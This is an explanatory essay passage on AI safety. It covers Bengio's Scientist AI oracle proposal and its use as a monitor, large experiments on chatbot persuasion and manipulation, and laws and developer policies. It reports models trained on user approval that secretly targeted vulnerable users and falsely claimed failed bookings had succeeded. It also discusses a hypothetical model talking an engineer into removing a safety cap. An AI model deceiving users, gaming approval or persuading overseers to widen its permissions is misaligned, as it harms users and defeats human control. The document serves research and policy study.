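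Current language models learn from what people write, which includes lies and mistakes. Bengio and his colleagues would record the source along with each claim. The training data would contain "the technician wrote that the sensor works" instead of stating "the sensor works" as a fact. The system would then have to explain why the technician wrote it. The sensor may work, or he may have lied so he could leave early. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio compared today's training to teaching an actor to imitate or please people, and his own plan to training a psychologist who tries to understand them.

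The proposal is meant to leave the system no freedom to steer its readers. Each question should have exactly one correct probability, so the system can't choose between answers according to their effects. The system keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, much as with the counterfactual oracle, and a second copy of the system can judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

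Bengio and his colleagues also argue that a theory with a hidden goal is unlikely to become dominant during training. The world model gives shorter theories a higher initial probability, which halves with each extra bit of length. A goal that took 10 extra bits to describe would therefore make a theory 1,024 times less probable initially. The argument holds only if the goal adds length without improving the theory's predictions. They expect a hidden goal to make the predictions worse, but they call for more research on the threat.

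These guarantees apply to an ideal system. The real one would be a neural network that approximates the correct probabilities, and its errors could be large on unusual questions. A question that contradicts itself has no correct probability, so the system could give any number. The proposal is to reject such questions, along with very improbable ones. The paper is a research plan, and its safety claims have not been tested on a working system.

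Yudkowsky had objected to oracles in general long before, in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that a powerful system that doesn't share human values is dangerous even if it "only 'wants to answer questions'". In his view, someone has to weigh the consequences of each answer, and a system can do this well only if it cares about the same consequences as people do. Bengio's second copy partly addresses this objection, because it estimates the probability that an answer will do harm without needing to care about the result. But people must still define harm and choose the highest acceptable probability. A limit low enough to block every dangerous chemistry answer would probably block many useful ones too.

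Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and software would block the action if the risk were too high. He argued in the talk that the monitor doesn't need to be an agent, because it only has to predict. This is a sensible use, but it removes the protection that the argument for oracles depends on, because software acts on the answer and no person can decline to. If the Scientist AI wrongly rated a tenfold overdose as harmless, the pumps would deliver it unless the utility had kept its cap.

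Anyone can also turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and having software carry out the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this and recommends laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards. When the interviewer Rob Wiblin later asked whether the design was more compatible with agency than people had realised, Bengio agreed and admitted he could have explained it better.

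The utility could do this with a few lines of code. Every seven minutes, a program would query the model for the dose most likely to keep chlorine at 1 milligram per litre, and send the reply to the pumps. The model would still only answer questions, but the system as a whole would be at level 5.

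## How far can AI persuasion change what people believe and do?

A model at level 1 cannot raise the chlorine dose, but it can try to persuade the engineer to raise it. Researchers have measured how well language models persuade people in large randomised experiments, most of which follow a similar plan. A participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats with a model instructed to change her mind, and rates the statement again. A control group usually has a neutral chat or none. An effect of 10 points means that people who chatted with the persuasive model ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its position than the control group.

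Participants give up nothing by changing a rating, so some experiments also ask them to act, for example by signing a petition or giving away part of their pay. The results for actions differ from those for beliefs.

### Stated beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is one of the best-known early studies of using AI to correct false beliefs. In it, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated.

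In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models, in conversations that averaged nine minutes and covered 707 issues in total. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect. The starting effects come from the accepted version of the paper, which includes them for comparison.

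| Change | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute of the leading models | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
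| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's product from the year before.

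Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. Some versions of the chatbot were given participants' age, gender, party and reasons for their opinions, but no method of using this information added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

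Persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The false claims were probably a by-product of persuasiveness rather than a cause of it. A Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

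Elections are another test of AI persuasion, since many voters have already made up their minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had voters chat with a model randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

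Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia press release, 2025), so a warning alone did not protect them. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about character. In all three countries, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models persuade better than skilled people, which the results above do not show. In three experiments on British policy, participants had a typed conversation with either a person or one of several leading models, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

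| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI models without those limits | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the average for AI.

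The models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The limited models still had an effect of about 10 points, so volume does not explain all of their persuasiveness.

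Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. The ability to weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory can therefore also be used to strengthen it, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI persuaded people to adopt such theories.

### Petitions and donations

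Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 responses) and 19.7 in the second (9,950 responses). In the first experiment, people also gave the petition's sponsor about 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

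The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase among the eight strategies in the second experiment. Getting people to plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

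Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. It may therefore be easier for a chatbot to get people to act on a wish they already have than to give them a new one. For the utility, an engineer who already finds the dose cap annoying is thus a bigger concern than one who believes in it.

In the fourth experiment of the study with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, with a model about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about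 21 pence.

That is a large advantage over professionals, but the canvassers had to type, without copying and pasting, and might do better in person. Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is also very different from giving away savings.

### Instructions to manipulate

Persuasion with accurate facts leaves people able to judge for themselves, whereas manipulation tries to bypass their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a study of manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants chose between two investment funds or two food supplements, or took a position on a public policy. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such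 as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent information.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the favoured fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
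| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the favoured supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Paid for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows on switching cover only people who initially preferred the other option. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

The comparison is stricter than in the other experiments because the cards were also one-sided, so it measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In finance, conversation had a large added effect on beliefs and a smaller one on how people used real money. The differences in donations and supplement purchases were small enough that they could be due to chance. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

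When the model was told to manipulate people in the policy conversations, the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but hardly any more people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and blaming an out-group with slightly more. The counts of manipulative tactics are uncertain, because another model identified them and agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of a set of difficult examples.

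### Companion chatbots

These experiments may leave out the people most at risk. Akbulut and colleagues did not test conversations about mental health, companionship or romance. A companion chatbot plays a friend or partner and may talk with the same person every day for months. A user can be harmed, for example by withdrawing from friends, without doing anything the chatbot was trying to get them to do.

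Research on this kind of harm is at an earlier stage. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

The court cases involve much worse harm. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and contributed to his death. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but at that stage a court assumes the allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided what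 caused his death.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility.

Chat logs can establish what a chatbot wrote to someone, which makes some of these allegations easier to check than claims about a private conversation between two people. It is much harder to find out whether the user would have died without the chatbot. Lawsuits also can't provide a rate of harm to compare with the experimental results, because they start from deaths and leave out everyone who used the same service safely or was helped by it. The cases are still a good reason to study vulnerable users.

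### Why the effects may be smaller in ordinary life

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns had spent heavily on leaflets, calls and visits, so expecting chatbots to swing elections requires a reason to think they would be more persuasive than these methods.

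The biggest obstacle to persuading people with AI is getting their attention. Researchers pay participants to read long messages that most people would ignore. Suppose a campaign got 2% of voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot and shifted each of them by 13 points. The average shift across all voters would be 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 points. Doubling the chatbot's audience would raise that average as much as doubling its persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected in 2025 that people may be least willing to have the long, detailed conversations that persuade best. Their participants averaged seven turns when only two were required for payment, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

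Most of the effects also fade:

| Experiment | Outcome | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | The full effect after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on policy | 36% to 42% of the effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Views on candidates and ballot questions | About a third after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on policy | 1.9 of 12.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
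| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donation to charity | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

In the policy figures, most of the effect appears to fade in the first few weeks and a small part appears to last much longer, although the studies used different models. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk to 0.4 points by the final survey, too little to distinguish from zero.

In addition, each participant heard only one side of the issue, so none of these experiments tested chatbots competing to persuade the same person. In a real campaign, both sides could use chatbots, and their effects might largely cancel out. They might not if one side had a better model, or if one company supplied both sides and decided which positions its models would argue for, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues raise.

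The 2026 results answer some of the sceptics' objections. The petition and donation experiments show that models can change what people do, at least when the action takes little effort or money. The comparison with debaters and canvassers shows that AI is persuasive even by their standards, at least in typed conversation. A difference in participants' ratings was also still there months later, which would be hard to explain if they had changed their ratings just to please the researchers.

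The same results strengthen the objection that effects fade, since about 85% of the effect on opinions had disappeared by the last survey and the effect on donations was undetectable. They don't resolve the objections about attention or competing messages. None of the experiments measured a real campaign's effect on the votes people cast.

Getting people's attention is harder for a campaign than for a chatbot they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week without being paid to. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would already have this audience and could repeat the message whenever the subject came up. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would keep the persuasive effect from fading or make it larger.

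### Could a model talk the engineer into removing the cap?

A system that can only communicate can still have considerable influence over opinions and small, immediate actions. In these experiments, a single conversation could shift a policy opinion by about 13 points or get an extra 13 to 20 people in every 100 to sign a petition. Most of the change in opinion disappears within months, but a signature or a payment remains after the person's enthusiasm has gone. Changes to a system's permissions also remain. If a model persuaded the utility's engineer to remove the cap on the dose, the cap would stay off until she put it back, even if she later changed her mind.

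Nobody can estimate the chance of that happening from the existing results, because the participants were members of the public with little at stake, while the engineer has training, a procedure to follow and a town that depends on her. Knowing about a policy is also different from being responsible for a waterworks, but knowledge does seem to help people resist persuasion a little. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

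Other features of her job could make her easier to persuade. She works with the model every day and may have come to rely on it, as the doctors who accepted ChatGPT's faulty advice did. The model could also raise the issue at a favorable time, such as a night when the cap is causing extra work. It would only need to give her a plausible technical reason to do something she already has the authority to do, not change her values.

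Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry, that a system with the wrong goals could persuade the people who audit it, but they don't test this in their experiments. Evidence is also missing on whether AI can influence large donations, medical decisions and other high-stakes actions, or persuade a whole team.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether a model can persuade people to expand its permissions. They could have trained operators run a simulated plant, instruct a model to persuade them to remove the cap, and compare how often they agree with how often they agree to a written request that makes the same case. Running the test over several weeks of shifts would also show whether operators who refuse on the first night still refuse on the twentieth. Until someone runs such a test, the utility has no good reason to assume that its engineer would always refuse.

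## Can an AI system's communication be restricted?

The utility could limit what its model writes to the engineer, as it already limits the doses the model can set. Software can enforce a dose limit by comparing the dose with a number, but no number separates a fair argument from a manipulative one. Useful advice is also supposed to change people's decisions, so the utility would first have to decide which kinds of influence to prevent.

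### Persuasion or manipulation?

To distinguish manipulation, which bypasses people's judgement, from other persuasion by AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set out four criteria:

- **Incentive:** changing people's beliefs or behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve an objective. This doesn't require a humanlike mind.
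- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one definition they discuss, the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

Three imaginary chatbots talk to the same user. A stop-smoking coach shows her pictures of diseased lungs whenever she is tempted to smoke. A companion praises her and takes her side whenever she complains about her friends. A political adviser answers her questions about a referendum accurately, but gives only facts that favour one side.

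| Criterion | Stop-smoking coach | Flattering companion | One-sided adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if training rewards smoke-free days | Yes, if training rewards high ratings | Depends on how the developer trained it |
| Intent | Probably | Unclear, as it may only be copying flattery from its training text | Probably, if it always omits the same side |
| Covertness | Low, because she asked for the pressure | High, because she doesn't know why it praises her | High, unless it tells her which side it supports |
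| Harm | Unlikely | Likely, if she withdraws from her friends | Disputed |

The coach's pictures work through fear and may give the user no new information. Even so, Carroll and colleagues don't consider graphic warnings about smoking clearly manipulative. They think someone who knows about an attempt to influence her and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded rather than manipulated.

The companion chatbot is the clearest case of manipulation, but even there the harm depends on what the user would have done without it. She might have seen more of her friends, or she might have been alone.

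The adviser is harder to classify because everything it writes is true. True statements can also manipulate, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. If the adviser announced which side it supported, it would become an open advocate, but it might be no less persuasive, since a warning did not protect the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can act most directly on incentive, because it depends on how they train the system. Carroll and colleagues analyse it with diagrams of cause and effect. The companion's reply affects the user's mood, her mood affects her rating, and her rating determines the reward. Because her mood is on the path from reply to reward, the system has an incentive to change it. If a psychologist rated the replies instead, that path would disappear, though the system would then have an incentive to impress the psychologist.

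One option is to change a system's action space so that it can't affect people at all. This would remove the incentive but also the value of most chatbots. A program that chooses maths exercises, for example, is useless unless it changes what students believe about maths.

### Limits on messages

The utility has several ways to restrict its model's messages without forbidding them altogether.

| Limit | What it makes harder | What users lose |
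|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | Elaborate arguments | Explanations and follow-up questions |
| Forbidden topics | Pressure on a particular decision | Honest warnings about it |
| Short replies | Overwhelming a reader with claims | Detail |
| Limited contact time | Dependence, and influence that builds slowly | Help with long tasks |
| No memory or personal data | Exploiting one person's weaknesses | Advice that takes account of earlier conversations |
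| No unprompted messages | Reaching people who didn't ask for advice | Reminders and alarms |
| No reward for user approval | Learning to flatter or tell pleasing lies | A cheap measure of what users find helpful |

Ordinary software can enforce a word limit or a time limit and clear the system's memory. A ban on a topic is harder to enforce because it requires judging what a message means. If a utility barred its model from arguing about a dose cap, the model could still report only the readings that made the cap look dangerous. To catch this, a filter would have to identify the readings the model left out.

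The low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers, is an extreme form of the first limit. Shorter, slower replies are less drastic, but they removed only about a quarter of the models' persuasive effect in the comparison with debaters. Deleting personal data would probably reduce the average effect of a single conversation even less, because personalisation added so little to it.

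However, averages can hide the people who most need protection. Memory and personal data matter more if a system can use them to find the few users who are easy to exploit. Contact time also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommendation system can't addict anyone in one step but might do so over many. Experiments with single conversations therefore can't show how much a daily limit would help.

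The main obstacle to persuading people is getting their attention, and a ban on unprompted messages makes that harder for an AI system. The water utility can't adopt a complete ban because it wants an alarm when chlorine falls at night. It could allow an alarm that contains only the reservoir's name, the reading and the time, and let the engineer ask the system for anything more.

### Training on user approval

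*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what models learn when their training rewards approval. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. The model talked with simulated users, and other language models gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

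They ran this in four settings, using about 128,000 opening situations in total:

| Setting | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Users discuss a personal problem, such as drug use | To encourage the harmful behaviour they wanted to hear endorsed |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of it |
| Users ask whether to try something harmful | To leave out the bad consequences |
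| Users ask political questions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under this training.

Every user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so a further experiment in the therapy-like setting made only 2% of users open to exploitation. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

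A small calculation shows why training can favour such targeting. Suppose that vulnerable users approve of 90% of harmful replies but only 20% of honest ones, and that other users approve of 10% and 80%. The average approval rates are then:

- honest with everyone: 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 78.8%
- harmful with everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%
- harmful only with vulnerable users: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 80.2%

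Targeting has an advantage of only 1.4 percentage points, but training that maximises approval will still tend towards it. An auditor could easily miss the result. If 2% of conversations involve vulnerable users, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between the targeted model and the original.

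The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did not reduce the harm much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

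Deleting personal data might have made the targeting harder, but it wouldn't have stopped the false booking claims, which worked because users couldn't see that the tool had failed. Showing users the tool's actual result would address that problem without requiring any judgement about manipulation.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers had another model write backgrounds implying that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the targeting persisted when they removed the explicit description. They also couldn't train the chatbot stably on longer conversations of up to ten steps. The results show that this kind of training can produce such behavior, but they don't measure how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

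Real products have since provided some evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The flattery was much milder than the behaviour in the simulation, and the ratings may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI had also changed other parts of the training.

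Later studies with human participants have mostly tested models given a hidden goal, rather than models that acquired one in training. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which such models steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the models were not told which tactics to use. Removing the reward for approval would not prevent this, because an operator can supply the hidden goal in a prompt.

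### Do labels weaken persuasion?

Labelling text as AI-generated gives readers a reason to be careful without changing the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether readers respond to such labels. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it.

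Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the low end of that interval, the label would remove about 18% of the average effect (1.73/9.74). Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so most had noticed it.

Older participants were an exception, as their support rose by about 3 points less when the label named an AI model than when it named a human expert. The word "expert" in the AI label may have made it reassuring. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people had firm opinions and corrected factual errors in the messages, so a label might work differently on a false message about a familiar issue.

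Other experiments on labeling messages as AI-written have had mixed results, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, people thought less of the source but were just as willing to use its advice. In a third, the label had almost no negative effect when the messages matched the reader's personality.

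The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers measured. People can rate a message as unconvincing and still move towards its position. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading, which is the better test of whether a label protects readers.

A warning about specific manipulative tactics might help users more than a "written by AI" label, which doesn't show what is wrong with an argument. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents an interface that reveals these tactics to users during the conversation, and evaluates it by how far their beliefs shift. Users get information they can act on while they are deciding. However, a tactic detector will make mistakes, and could discredit good advice by flagging it.

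### What the law requires

Legislators have relied on disclosure more than the experiments would justify, but they have also banned some practices.

| Law | In force | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Bans certain harmful manipulation and exploitation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Regular disclosure, and a procedure for users at risk of suicide |
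| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure, a suicide procedure and extra protection for minors |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | August 2025 | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals |
| China's rules on human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Duties for services that imitate human personality and emotional contact |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with similar requirements for distorted behaviour and significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability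 or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The stop-smoking coach would be allowed under these tests. The accurate political adviser probably would be too, because a changed vote is hard to classify as significant harm. The companion's status is uncertain. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so to ban the companion, a regulator would have to treat loneliness as part of the user's social situation or prove that the flattery was a manipulative technique.

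Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The Digital Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add these marks to the output of generators already on the market. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore avoid disclosure by having an editor approve the text.

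New York requires a companion chatbot to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. It must do this at the start of a user's first interaction each day and at least every three hours while an interaction continues. The operator must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

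California requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human when a reasonable person could mistake it for one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision from the bill that would also have restricted rewards designed to keep users engaged.

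In experiments, 14-minute conversations shifted opinions, and a user could have 12 of them before a three-hour reminder appeared. These reminders may help someone who has lost track of time, but they offer little protection against a persuasive argument.

Illinois restricts what AI may do in therapy. A licensed therapist may use AI for administration and, with the client's consent, for some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Companies can't offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law doesn't cover self-help materials or peer support, so whether it applies to a general chatbot depends largely on when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy.

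China's regulator went further into product design. Its December 2025 draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or cause addiction, and would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the rule on design goals addresses incentive as well as covertness. A regulator can look for that incentive in the company's training data and product targets without having to prove how any one message affected a user.

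### Two developers' policies

Developers can also decide not to release a model that is too good at manipulation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have taken opposite positions on whether to set a threshold for this ability.

Google DeepMind introduced its threshold in September 2025. The current version, in the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies to a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", if the change is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. If a model reaches this threshold, the company must produce a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally.

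Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security against theft of the model's weights, reasoning that this harm develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. The company tests both how well its models manipulate people and how often they try (Google DeepMind, 2026). These tests included the investment and supplement experiments with Gemini 3 Pro.

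The framework gives no number for a "substantial" change, so outsiders can't tell whether the effects measured so far would count. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The threshold concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others, and the framework has a separate heading for models that might undermine human control by themselves.

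OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

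OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, but didn't explain which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for tracing where content came from. Since then it has handled persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

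Most opinion changes fade, which supports OpenAI's decision, but the effects of an action such as removing a safety limit don't. The 2025 framework covers part of that danger in other categories. It lists deception under "undermining safeguards" and tricking people during a cyberattack under "long-range autonomy". Both are research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting capability thresholds.

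OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the reported reason was cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. In the new version, OpenAI expects models to help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully meet the new standard.

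Google DeepMind's approach is better suited to a capability that might grow suddenly, because setting a threshold commits the company to keep measuring the capability. OpenAI's approach covers everyday behaviour that will never come near a severe-harm threshold. A developer could adopt both.

### Free expression, vague rules and lost advice

Restrictions on persuasion can easily come to limit opinion too, because a government that decides which arguments are manipulative could use that power against its critics. The Chinese draft rules that forbade emotional manipulation also forbade content that harms the nation's honour. The US constitution protects the right to receive information as well as to speak. However, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

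A legislature can avoid much of this danger by regulating how a system communicates instead of which views it expresses. Rules against hiding sponsors, sending children unprompted messages or training systems on users' approval apply equally to every political position. Disclosure requirements add information without removing any. A ban on particular topics is much harder to defend, and is easiest to justify where society already reserves the activity for professionals, as Illinois does with therapy.

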